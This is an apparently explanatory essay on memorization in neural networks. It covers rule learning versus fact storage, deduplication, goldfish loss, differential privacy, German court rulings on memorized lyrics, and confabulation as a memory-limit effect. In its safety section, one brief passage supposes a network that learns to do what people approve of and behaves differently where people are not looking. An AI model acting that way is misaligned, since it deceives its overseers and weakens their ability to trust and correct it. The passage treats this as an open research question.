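If memorizing facts gets in the way of learning rules, adding facts to a network's training data should make it worse at applying the rules. Barron and White (2025) tested this with four small networks in *Too Big to Think*. They trained each one from scratch on single-digit addition and subtraction, leaving out 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5, then tested it ten times on each of those four problems. They also trained the same designs separately on 50 sentences naming capital cities, and on the arithmetic and the sentences together.

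| Weights | Withheld sums, trained on sums only | Capitals, trained on capitals only | Withheld sums, trained on both | Capitals, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,500–2,100 | 40 of 40 | 8.2% | 0 of 40 | 2.0% |
| About 5,300–6,600 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 87.6% |
| About 20,000–23,000 | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| About 10.6 million | 0 of 40 | 100% | 0 of 40 | 100% |

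Only the smallest network solved the withheld sums, and it lost that ability when it also had to learn the capitals. Barron and White conclude that small networks have to learn the rule because they can't store the cases, while larger ones store the cases without learning the rule. Training the largest network for 1.5 million steps made no difference.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The three larger networks failed on the withheld sums before they had seen any capitals, so learning the capitals did not cause that failure. The smallest network could not handle arithmetic and capitals together, and got only 31 percent of additions right, although it had trained on nearly all of them. Its earlier success was also narrow. On problems with numbers up to 19, it got none of the additions right and under 5 percent of the subtractions, so it had not learned addition in general.

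Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, studied the same competition mathematically. In their model, a network trains on examples *x*, each a list of *d* numbers with a label *y* of +1 or −1. With probability 1 − *ε*, the label follows a hidden rule,

*y* = sign(*w*\* · *x* / √*d*),

where *w*\* is a fixed list of *d* numbers that the network never sees. With probability *ε*, the label is a coin toss, which the network can only memorize. English verbs are a mixture of this kind. Most past tenses add *-ed*, but a speaker has to memorize *went*.

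Farné and colleagues separately counted wrong answers on new examples that follow the rule and wrong answers on the coin-toss examples from training. A network with enough spare weights could keep both low. For many of the simpler networks, however, the penalty on large weights that worked best for the rule also erased some of the memorized labels, so there was a trade-off between the two. In an experiment with photographs, this trade-off was much smaller for deeper networks that learned their own way of representing the images. Language models are also deep networks that learn their own representations, which is a reason not to expect them to behave like Barron and White's smallest network.

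### Why rare examples are worth memorizing

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020), Vitaly Feldman argued that a learner may have to memorize individual examples to do well on new cases. His argument depends on the fact that most large datasets contain many rare types.

Suppose a program has to tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones, and trains on 10,000 labeled photos. Common species account for 80 percent of all photos. The other 20 percent come from 4,000 rare species, each of which accounts for one photo in 20,000, and nothing about the other species reveals whether a rare one is poisonous. The chance that a given rare species appears exactly once in the training photos is

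10,000 · (1/20,000) · (1 − 1/20,000)⁹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.30,

so about 1,200 species will appear once. Together they will account for about 6 percent of future photos. A program that remembers the single example, and can recognize the species again, gets all of these right. One that ignores one-off examples has to guess and gets half of them wrong, which costs it 3 percentage points of accuracy.

Some one-off examples will be outliers that never come up again. Memorizing them does little harm, and the program can't distinguish them from the useful ones, so it does best to memorize both kinds.

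This contradicts part of Karpathy's argument. A rare case may have no pattern to find, and then the stored example is the best guide. A medical model trained to disregard one-off examples would lose accuracy mainly on rare diseases. But Feldman's argument is about labels. A program can remember that a species is poisonous without keeping the whole photo, so it doesn't follow that a language model needs the exact wording of a rare page. Gavin Brown, Feldman and colleagues (2021) did construct tasks in which any accurate learner has to store nearly everything about many of its examples, including irrelevant details, but how closely ordinary text resembles those tasks is unclear.

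### Whether knowledge gets in the way

Karpathy had seen models rely on memorized examples in his own programming. He had written his own version of a standard component for training on several chips, and the coding models of 2025 kept trying to restore the standard one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts this in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* and says he has noticed the same habit, but he explains it differently. In his view, the models reasonably expected the standard component, since hardly anyone writes their own, and the fault was that they couldn't recognize that Karpathy had.

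Mowshowitz accepts that a small model is cheaper to run, but writes, "I don't buy that knowledge tends to get in the way." He predicts that the cognitive core hypothesis is wrong. He thinks a version of himself that was equally intelligent but knew much less would be "kind of dumb" in practice, as young people can be. When Patel pointed out that small children forget nearly everything but learn languages easily, Karpathy found the comparison telling. Mowshowitz replies that children are partly born ready to learn language and spend an enormous amount of time on it, and that adults learn harder things.

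Sean Goedecke's *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?* raises another objection, that reasoning may depend on the examples from which a model learned it. People learn a technique from concrete cases and apply it more widely only after much practice, so removing the cases might remove the technique. He also cites Anthropic research which found that a large model has internal patterns for broad concepts such as "animal" or "pet", where a small one has a pattern only for "dog". If that holds generally, extra size helps abstraction, contrary to what Barron and White found.

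Several experiments have tried to measure how much models rely on what they know. *SynthWorlds* (2025) describes two sets of documents with the same structure of connections, one about the real world and one about an invented world where knowledge from training is useless. Models did better on the real-world set, and letting them search the documents narrowed the gap but did not close it. *MemoReason* (2026) pairs questions about real facts with invented questions that need the same reasoning. Scores were significantly lower on the invented questions, but direct recall of the relevant facts was not the main reason in recent models. *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* (2025) reports that models' skill at simple algorithms transfers poorly to obscure programming languages, and hypothesizes that this happens because knowledge and reasoning are entangled.

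These gaps show that models, like people, do better on familiar material, but not that a model with less knowledge would do better on unfamiliar material. Suppose a model scores 80 percent on real-world questions and 65 percent on invented ones. Removing its knowledge might lower the first score to 65 and leave the second unchanged, which would close the gap but make the model worse. To support Karpathy's view, an experiment has to show that removing knowledge raises the score on unfamiliar tasks.

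### Reasoning models that know little

Small models have become very good at mathematics. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 3 billion weights that scored 94.3 on the 2026 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, compared with 91.7 for Google's far larger Gemini 3 Pro. It also succeeded in 123 of 128 attempts at recent programming-contest problems. But on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that require much more knowledge, it scored 70.2 to Gemini's 91.9. *HRM-Text* (2026) reports that a compact model of a different design also did well on mathematics without the broad factual memory that comes from training on trillions of tokens.

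Facts are harder to compress than skills. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models on 1,400 questions about facts that nobody could work out by reasoning, such as the founding year of a little-known institution. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of weights, but newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. The estimated gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, indistinguishable from zero, whereas a gain of 1.29 points would have matched the pace at which other abilities have been fitted into smaller models. A cognitive core could therefore keep shrinking without losing its skill at mathematics, but it would know fewer and fewer facts.

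This supports Karpathy's view that strong reasoning can fit in a small model, but not his view that memory does harm. Gemini 3 Pro stores far more knowledge than VibeThinker-3B and reasons about as well, scoring higher on a set of Olympiad-level problems (83.1 against 76.4). Xu and colleagues also started from an existing model and trained it on solutions from stronger, larger ones, so its skill came partly from models that have a great deal of knowledge. Karpathy expects his core to be made in much the same way.

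A fairer test would compare two models that differ only in what they could memorize. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues, 2026) came closest to this. The researchers trained pairs of models with between 135 million and 3 billion weights on the same text, except that one model in each pair saw placeholders such as PERSON184 instead of the names of people, places and organizations. That model learned how sentences about a person work without learning facts about any particular person, though the program that removed the names missed about 13 percent of them. When asked factual questions without a passage to consult, it did little better than chance.

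The model did better than an otherwise identical ordinary model when given a passage to read. With 1.7 billion weights and 20 billion training tokens, it correctly answered 56.7 percent of questions about Wikipedia passages, compared with 49.8 percent for the ordinary model. On a test of spotting unsupported statements, it scored 80.3 percent, compared with 70.4 percent. Other ways of damaging the training text, such as masking random words or shuffling names, helped only slightly.

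This is the best evidence that less stored knowledge can improve what a model does with new information. But the gain was in reading, so it is weak evidence about planning or solving unfamiliar problems. The placeholders also mark which words refer to people and which to places, and that hint may account for part of the improvement. Both models were weak by current standards, and Cohen and colleagues trained each further on every test, so a large general-purpose model might not benefit in the same way.

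*Digital Metabolism* (2026) describes an experiment that removed 15 facts from a trained model with half a billion weights, after which the model seemed to get better at mathematics. Fifteen facts take up almost none of such a model's capacity, so any improvement probably came from the extra training rather than from the freed capacity. The paper calls the result suggestive.

### Whether such a system would be safer

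On safety, Gwern argues that current models behave well partly through memorized fragments and tricks, which may fail in situations unlike their training. In his view, a network that had learned the rule behind a large body of moral writing would keep behaving well when circumstances changed, as a decent adult does. He also expects the rule to be compact enough for people to inspect.

There is little evidence that better generalization makes a system more trustworthy. Nanda and colleagues could read the method for adding numbers out of their network, so a network that has replaced memorized answers with a rule can be easier to inspect, at least when it is tiny. But addition has one right answer for every pair of numbers, which leaves few rules that a network could learn and still generalize. Moral writing is consistent with more than one rule. A network could learn from it to do what is right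 or to do what people approve of, and its behavior would differ only where people are mistaken or not looking. Better generalization would make the network follow its rule more consistently, even if it had learned the wrong one.

Gwern proposes testing catapulting on arithmetic and on images altered to fool a classifier. These tests would show whether it improves reasoning and robustness, but they wouldn't measure values. He accepts that his proposal doesn't solve AI safety in general, and presents it as a possible starting point. A small memory also doesn't guarantee predictable behavior. Barron and White's smallest network got every addition wrong once the numbers went past nine, a failure that couldn't have been predicted from its perfect score on the withheld sums.

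RobD (2025) goes further in *Perfect Memory Might Be Anti-Alignment* and suggests that an AI with perfect recall could never settle on stable values. This conjecture is untested.

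## Training a model not to memorize private or copyrighted text

Suppose a model's training text includes a single hospital note recording that a woman named Anna Berg has Huntington's disease, and thousands of copies of the lyrics to "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a German pop hit by the songwriter Kristina Bach. Berg needs her diagnosis kept private, so a chatbot that paraphrases the note harms her as much as one that quotes it. Bach needs protection only for her wording. Copyright lets anyone say that her song is about a night out, as long as they don't copy her lines.

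Developers can limit memorization by removing repeated text before training, leaving some tokens out of the loss, or adding noise to the weight updates. Only adding noise gives Berg any guarantee, but it also reduces the model's accuracy the most.

### Removing repeats

Deduplication removes repeated text from the training data. A program splits each document into short, overlapping runs of words and computes a number, called a hash, from each run. Identical runs get identical hashes, so documents that share most of their hashes are near-copies, and the program keeps only one of them. Stricter versions also delete all but one copy of any long passage that appears in otherwise different documents.

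This works because repetition is the main cause of verbatim recall. Katherine Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that models trained on deduplicated text produced memorized passages about a tenth as often. In the same year, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues found that models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about a thousand times as often as a passage with one.

Song lyrics are hard to deduplicate completely because copies differ. One page prints guitar chords between the lines, another quotes only the chorus, and a third is full of typing errors. If a deduplication program missed one percent of 5,000 copies, 50 would remain, which may be enough for a model to memorize the words.

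Deduplication doesn't help Berg, since her note appears only once. The model probably loses little general knowledge, because a well-known fact appears in many differently worded documents, all of which stay in the training data.

### Goldfish loss

Abhimanyu Hans and colleagues introduced goldfish loss in 2024. The model trains on every document as usual, but a fixed share of the tokens doesn't count. At each position, the training program computes a hash from the tokens just before it. If the result falls in a range that comes up one time in *k*, the program leaves the next token out of the loss, which becomes

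*L* = −(1/|*G*|) · Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁), summed over the positions *i* in *G*,

where *G* is the set of positions that still count. The model reads the missing token when it predicts later ones, but training never adjusts the weights to predict that token itself. If the model later tries to recite the passage, it has to guess at that point.

The program has to leave out the same tokens in every copy. If it chose at random each time, a token left out of one copy of a song would count in the next, and the model would soon learn the whole song. Hashing the preceding text avoids this because the same text always gives the same choice.

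A passage of 200 tokens has about 200/*k* missing ones. If the model has learned all the others perfectly, and guesses each missing token correctly with probability *p*, independently of the rest, its chance of reciting the whole passage is

*p*^(200/*k*).

| Tokens left out | Missing from 200 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 50 | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.5% | 61% |
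| 1 in 10 | 20 | about 1 in a million | 12% | 82% |
| 1 in 50 | 4 | 6% | 66% | 96% |

Goldfish loss therefore works well on surprising wording and badly on predictable wording. Rhymes and repeated lines make pop lyrics fairly predictable.

A failed recitation may also be very close to the original. With one token in four left out and *p* at 0.9, the model would get about five tokens wrong out of 200. An exact-match test would miss the copying, but anyone who knew the song would recognize it. The real number of errors could be higher, since one wrong word may lead to others.

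Small differences between copies are a bigger problem. A typing error or an inserted chord changes the hash, and therefore which of the following tokens the program leaves out. Suppose the program leaves out one token in four, and the song circulates in three versions whose missing tokens are unrelated. Then only one token in 64 is missing from all three, or about three in a 200-token passage. If the model learns from all three versions, its chance of reciting the passage rises from 0.5 percent to 72 percent (with *p* at 0.9). Goldfish loss works best on exact copies, which deduplication also finds most easily.

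The largest test so far is Apertus, a pair of open models with 8 and 70 billion weights that Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released in September 2025. In *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report training both models on 15 trillion tokens with a variant of goldfish loss. The method suppressed verbatim recall even of text that the models had seen 128 times, though it failed in some cases, and the models still did well on standard tests. Ordinary models begin to recite passages after far fewer than 128 repetitions, so this is a strong result for exact copies. It is weaker evidence about a hit song, which may appear thousands of times in many versions.

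Whether goldfish loss protects Berg depends mostly on chance. If her diagnosis is a single token and the program leaves out one token in four, the model still has a 75 percent chance of being trained to predict the diagnosis. Useful knowledge is likely to be kept for the same reason, since a fact that appears in three differently worded sentences has only a 1 in 64 chance of being left out of all three.

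### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training item can change the resulting model. Let *D* be a set of training data that includes Berg's note, and *D*′ the same data without it. A training procedure *M* is (*ε*, *δ*)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outcomes,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^*ε* · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + *δ*,

and the same holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. In words, the note can make any outcome at most *e*^*ε* times as likely as it would have been without the note, plus a small allowance *δ*. The outcome can be anything that people later get the model to do, so the limit covers quotation, paraphrase and attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

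Google trained VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights, this way from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report in *VaultGemma* an *ε* of 2 and a *δ* of about 10⁻¹⁰. Since *e*² is about 7.4, a model that had a one in a million chance of naming Berg's disease without her note would have at most a 7.4 in a million chance with it. The limit protects less when the guess is already plausible. An insurer who is 1 percent sure that the note was in the training data could become at most about 7 percent sure by studying the model, but one who starts at 50 percent could reach 88 percent. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually reveal less.

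Ordinary training averages the changes that a batch of examples calls for and adjusts the weights accordingly. Private training adds two steps. It first computes the change *g*ᵢ for each example separately and shrinks it if its overall size is more than a fixed limit *C*,

*g*ᵢ ← *g*ᵢ · min(1, *C* / ‖*g*ᵢ‖).

This is called clipping. An unusual document such as Berg's note may call for a large change to the weights, and clipping puts a ceiling on it. The program then adds up the clipped changes, adds random noise, and divides by the number of examples *B*,

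update = (1/*B*) · (Σ *g*ᵢ + noise),

where the noise for each weight has a standard deviation of *σC*. One clipped note is hard to detect under this noise. If a thousand examples call for the same change, though, their contributions add up to as much as 1,000 *C* while the noise stays the same, so the model can still learn what many documents have in common.

Sinha and colleagues trained for 100,000 updates with a *σ* of 0.61 and randomly drawn batches of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. With 13 trillion tokens of data, any given sequence had roughly a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a particular batch, and the uncertainty about whether it was included gives further protection.

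The guarantee applies to one sequence, and Sinha and colleagues count repeated sequences separately. In general, *m* copies of a text multiply *ε* by *m*. Ten copies of Bach's lyrics would raise the limit from 7.4 to *e*²⁰, or about 485 million, which is no protection. Even Berg's note might have a weaker guarantee than the published one, because the developers repeated some documents in the training data. They used most sources fewer than three times, but a document could appear up to seven times, which would raise the limit to about 1.2 million.

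Sinha and colleagues took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and compared the next 50 tokens it produced with the original. They found no matches, either exact or within an edit distance of 10 percent, while every earlier Gemma model had memorized some passages. The true rate of such matches is therefore very likely below about three in a million. But the passages were a broad sample of the training data, so the test is weak evidence about the few texts with thousands of copies.

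This protection lowers VaultGemma's accuracy. It scored 11.2 percent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8 percent for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, scored 6 percent. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 was narrower on tests that depend less on isolated facts. With the score expected from random guessing subtracted from both, VaultGemma's score was about 80 percent of Gemma 3's on multiple-choice questions about social situations, 58 percent on easy science questions, and 28 percent on trivia. Gemma 3 was also trained on newer data with a newer method, so privacy doesn't account for the whole difference.

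### What happens to rare facts

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether private models leave out what they don't know or make things up. They gave several models the titles of Wikipedia articles and had them write the text. A program then split each text into individual claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that were correct.

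| Model | Articles on AI | Articles on science | Random older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma did worse than both Gemma 2 2B, which trained on the same mixture of data but is twice the size, and Gemma 3 1B, which is the same size but trained on different data. Neither size nor data is therefore likely to explain the whole gap. The science articles all date from after GPT-2's training and were probably in VaultGemma's training data, yet VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2 XL.

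Ramesh and colleagues also took GPT-J, an open model whose training data ends in 2020, and trained it further on about 20,000 newer articles. Before this training, 32.9 percent of its claims on AI topics were correct. Ordinary training raised this to 37.7 percent, and private training with an *ε* of 16 raised it to 33.8 percent. With an *ε* of 8 it was 31.6 percent, so the model had learned nothing measurable about these topics, though it kept what it knew from its original training.

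Because the checking program makes mistakes, five graduate students also graded claims from 30 of the AI topics. For topics on which both models had scored at least 50 percent, the source article supported 54 percent of the ordinary model's claims and 32 percent of the private model's (*ε* = 16). Where the private models lacked knowledge, they made false statements, often repeating the same ones. Ramesh and colleagues found that private training spreads a model's predictions over more possible next tokens, which makes wrong answers more likely. Distributing the noise adaptively didn't help. They did not try training the models to say "I don't know", which might reduce the false statements but wouldn't restore the missing knowledge.

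Some of this loss is unavoidable. Suppose only one document in the training data gives the year a village school opened. Differential privacy limits what the model can learn about that year just as it does for Berg's diagnosis, because each appears in only one document. If a model that had never seen the document would guess the year correctly 1 percent of the time, a model with VaultGemma's guarantee can get it right at most 7.4 percent of the time. A better method could not raise that limit while *ε* stays at 2. This is a serious drawback in any field where rare cases matter.

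The guarantee is much looser for facts with more than one source. In this example, two documents raise the limit to about 55 percent, and three remove it. But the noise in present methods prevents far more learning than the guarantee requires. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned facts that it saw 15 times in total. With an *ε* of 30, it needed 900 repetitions, and at 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even after 900. Yet an *ε* of 13 would allow a model to learn a fact from one example, since *e*¹³ is over 400,000.

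These thresholds probably don't apply directly to large models. The experiment used only five facts at each level of repetition and a tiny training set, so there were few examples to outweigh the noise. VaultGemma has a stricter *ε* of 2 and can still answer some trivia questions, helped by training in batches of half a million sequences. Developers may therefore recover much of the lost accuracy on common facts with more data and computing power, but they can't recover facts that appear only once.

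### Giving away the secret in other words

Tests of memorization mostly check whether a model recites its training text. Critics object that this is the wrong test for private information, because someone asking about Anna Berg wants to know her diagnosis, not the doctor's exact wording. A model trained with goldfish loss could never recite her doctor's note during testing and still reveal that she has Huntington's disease. Its developers might then release it, believing it was safe.

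Goldfish loss is meant for copyright, where the wording matters, so this objection is fair only for privacy. Differential privacy answers it better for a diagnosis that appears in only one sequence, because it limits disclosure in any words, and a paraphrase is just another outcome in the set *S*. But Berg's diagnosis might also appear in a referral letter and an email to her insurer, and the limit would then rise from 7.4 to *e*⁶, or about 400. An outsider's one in a million guess would still be very unlikely to succeed, but a one in a thousand guess could succeed up to 40 percent of the time. Developers could fix this by treating everything about one person as a single item, if they could work out which documents are about whom. They would also need more noise, or more people's data, to get the same *ε*.

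Differential privacy also doesn't prevent a model from reaching a private conclusion from other information. If a newspaper reported that Berg's father died of Huntington's disease, a model could infer that she had a 50 percent chance of inheriting it. This doesn't count as a breach under differential privacy, because the model could make the inference without training on her note, but Berg might still consider it one.

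Developers can also remove names and other identifying details before training, as Hernández-Cano and colleagues did for Apertus. When the filter catches everything, this protects Berg without adding noise. But a rare disease, a job and a home town may still identify her. Testing how well such filtering works is also difficult. In a 2026 talk summarized in RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, the computer scientist Ivan Habernal pointed out that when a model names the person behind an anonymized text, it may have worked out the person's identity or seen the original text in training.

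For Bach's lyrics, paraphrase is much less of a worry. The difficulty is output that has most of the original words and a few wrong ones.

### Memorized lyrics in court

On November 11, 2025, Munich's regional court, the Landgericht (LG) München I, ruled on outputs of this kind. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, had sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics, including "Atemlos", and the court ruled largely in its favor. According to the judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what a given song's lyrics were. They used GPT-4 and custom versions of GPT-4o, which they had told to act as lyrics experts and not to search the web. The chatbot gave versions that differed from the originals but were clearly recognizable.

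Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. OpenAI argued that its models contained no copy of them, because no identifiable part of the weights held a particular song, and a model generated a sequence of words only when it processed a prompt. It also argued that users can provoke almost any output. To show this, it gave a chatbot thirteen small riddles whose answers together made up lines from "Atemlos" and another of the songs. The court thought this helped GEMA's case, since GEMA's own questions were far less leading. The court also ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex to have been reproduced by chance.

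The court compared the models to an MP3 file, which discards the parts of a recording that people can't hear and still counts as a copy. It answered the point about location by comparing them to a type of JPEG image that scatters its information throughout the file. In its view, a model contains a copy if it can generate text that recognizably reproduces the song, however it stores the information. Lossy memory is therefore no defense under this ruling, and a model trained with goldfish loss that still got 195 of 200 tokens right would probably contain a copy.

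German law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. According to *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025), the court applied this exception to assembling the training data but not to copies that remain in the model. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, pay damages and disclose its revenue from them, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court dismissed GEMA's separate complaint that ChatGPT had attributed altered lyrics to the songwriters.

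The ruling gives developers a reason to prevent memorization during training. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that they might comply by filtering outputs, obtaining licences or retraining. But a filter would leave the copy in the model's weights, and the court prohibited copies there as well as in the model's answers.

OpenAI appealed to Munich's higher regional court in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still pending on July 31, 2026 (laut.de, *KI-Urteil*, 2026), when the lower court ruled for GEMA again, this time against the music generator Suno over six songs. GEMA's staff and lawyers had typed in each song's lyrics, title and style to see whether Suno would supply the tune. They entered the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos" but only four times for "Mambo No. 5" (LG München I, 2026).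 The court prohibited Suno from storing the songs in Germany as model weights, though that ruling isn't final either. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) notes that the ruling conflicts with an English one, which rejected the picture agency Getty Images' claim that an image generator contains copies of the pictures it was trained on.

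## Why limited memory produces confident false answers

The models that Ramesh and colleagues trained with privacy noise generated false statements about facts they had failed to learn, rather than omitting those facts. If reducing memory always has this effect, it will make models leak less training data but generate more false statements. Mathematical work from 2026 shows when this must happen. It happens because a model needs memory both to answer questions and to identify the ones it should leave unanswered.

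### What counts as confabulation

*Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, a patient whose memory is poor because of damage to the frontal part of his brain. Henry correctly reports that he is married and has four children, but he says he has been married for four months. If someone asks how he can already have four children, he explains that he adopted them. He believes both answers, although he has been married for 30 years and the children are biologically his.

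In medicine, a confabulation is a false memory that someone produces without meaning to deceive. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* gives this definition and adds that patients feel sure they are right and resist correction. The psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described confabulation in patients with amnesia in the 19th century. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* recounts that in 1901 Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished spontaneous confabulations from those that seem to cover an embarrassing gap. By analogy, a language model confabulates when it fills a gap in its memory with a false statement, without intent to deceive and without any sign that memory is missing.

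Confabulation differs from lying, in which the speaker knows the true answer and hides it, and from open guessing, in which the speaker warns that the answer may be wrong. It also differs from repeating a common misconception from training text, because in that case the model has accurately remembered what it read. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* describes a way to separate confabulations from such learned errors by asking a model the same question repeatedly, since a learned misconception would come out the same way each time. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, one model confabulated, sometimes giving the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

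*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses nearly the opposite test. It counts an error as confabulation only if the fact was missing from the model's training or the model learned it too weakly, so that no change at the time of asking would produce the right answer. The sotorasib answers may not meet that standard, since the model sometimes gets them right. Both definitions cover a model that has stored nothing about a fact and invents a different answer every time.

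The comparison with patients is only about behavior. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* points out that people and models both fill gaps with something coherent, but by very different mechanisms. In people, memory loss alone isn't enough to cause the most striking form of confabulation. Schnider (2013), in *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, describes a retired psychiatrist, a patient in his hospital, who kept leaving therapy sessions because she was convinced she had patients to see. Other people with equally severe amnesia don't behave like this. He thinks patients like her have lost a check on whether a memory belongs to the present, and gap-filling explains only some of the milder false remarks patients make in conversation.

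Schnider tests for this by showing people a long series of pictures and asking them which ones have already appeared in it. He then shows the same pictures again as a new series. Confabulating patients increasingly claim to have seen a picture in the current series when they have only seen it in the earlier one, while other amnesic patients don't. These errors are false positives, because the patients accept pictures they should reject. A program with no memory that answered "I don't know" to every question would never make this mistake, but avoiding it becomes difficult when a system has to answer some questions and decline others.

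### Knowing a fact as checking a list

*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (Guo and Li, 2026) treats knowledge as checking a list. Only a few of all the plausible claims of some kind, such as "Anna Berg was born on March 3", are true, and these make up the list. The model receives a claim and returns a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence that the claim is on the list.

Guo and Li consider only atomic facts, which can't be inferred from any rule, so the model has to store something about the list to do better than chance. They also assume that the model saw every fact in training and that every other claim is false. Under these favorable conditions, a model with unlimited memory would make no mistakes.

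The Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom invented in 1970, lets a program test whether an item is on a list when there is too little memory to store the list itself. The filter starts as a row of bits that are all 0. To add an item, the program computes several hashes from it, each of which points to a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To test an item, the program computes the hashes again and checks whether those bits are all 1. An item on the list always passes. Most other items fail because at least one of their bits is still 0, but sometimes the items on the list happen to have set all of those bits to 1. An item that isn't on the list then passes too, and nothing in the filter distinguishes it from one that is.

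Suppose the list contains 10,000 ID numbers of 13 digits each. Storing it exactly takes about 31 bits per number. The best possible filter that wrongly accepts one outsider in 100 takes 6.6 bits per number, and Bloom's design takes about 9.6. If the IDs had 20 digits, the exact list would take about 55 bits per number, but the filter would take no more. Allowing a small error rate therefore saves a lot of memory, and it saves more as the number of plausible claims grows.

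Guo and Li extended this to models that give scores and that may forget some facts. Let *P* be the distribution of the scores that a model gives to facts, and *Q* the distribution of the scores that it gives to false claims. When facts are a tiny share of all claims, the memory needed per fact, in bits, is the smallest value of

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*s*) log₂ (*P*(*s*) / *Q*(*s*)), summed over the scores *s*,

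among all pairs *P* and *Q* that keep the errors within the chosen limits. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. A model that scores facts and false claims alike needs no memory, because *P* equals *Q*. One that accepts every fact and a quarter of the false claims needs log₂(1/0.25), or 2 bits per fact. For a model that accepts some facts and no false claims at all, the cost is infinite. In a finite world, this means that the cost keeps rising with the number of plausible claims.

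### The cheapest way to be wrong

A model with only 2 bits per fact has to make some errors. It could, for example, forget some facts or give middling scores to everything it was unsure of. Log loss, the usual training penalty, seems to favor middling scores because it penalizes confident mistakes severely. The penalty is −ln *s* for a fact with score *s*, and −ln(1 − *s*) for a false claim. For a false claim, a score of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a score of 0.99 gives 4.6.

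Guo and Li proved that the best use of the memory is different. The model gives every fact the same high score. It gives most false claims a score of 0, but it gives the rest exactly the same score as the facts. The share of false claims in this last group is

*q* = 2^(−bits per fact),

so a model with 2 bits per fact treats a quarter of all false claims as if they were facts.

The Bloom filter helps explain why. If a claim fails the check, it is certainly not on the list, and 0 is the right score. If it passes, nothing in memory distinguishes it from a fact, so it gets a fact's score. To give in-between scores, the model would need memory that it could instead use to rule out more false claims. Raising the threshold for accepting a claim doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to accept the facts also accepts the falsehoods that pass the check.

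The shared score depends on how training weights facts and false claims. If they count equally, the loss is lowest at a score of 1/(1 + *q*), which is 0.8 for 2 bits per fact. That score is accurate on a test where half the claims are true, because four in five accepted claims will be facts. But each person has 364 false birthdays and one true one, so if someone checked every date, only about one accepted birthday in 92 would be right. The overconfidence therefore comes partly from the training mixture. A model trained on a realistic mixture would give every accepted birthday a score of about 1 percent, which is accurate but doesn't show which one is true. If it answered only when the score was at least 90 percent, it would never give a birthday.

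A model with limited memory can therefore avoid making false statements, but only by withholding facts that it partly remembers.

### Random strings and ISBNs

Guo and Li tested their prediction by training small networks, with between 8,767 and 33,085 weights, to recognize 15,145 random strings of 15 letters. Each of the 30,000 training rounds used all of these strings and the same number of new random ones. The networks gave most other strings scores near zero, but scored a visible share of them as highly as the real ones, as the theory predicts. They used about 12 percent more memory than the theoretical minimum for the errors they made. However, when training put little emphasis on the real strings, the scores for both real and other strings spread out, which the theory doesn't predict.

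Putting more weight on the facts made the networks recognize more of them, but it also made them accept many more false strings and store less information per fact. Guo and Li conclude that developers should emphasize rejecting false claims in training. In a variant where 0.3 percent of all possible strings were facts, one network stored 1.8 bits per fact. Even a perfect filter with that much memory would accept more than a quarter of the false strings if it recognized every fact.

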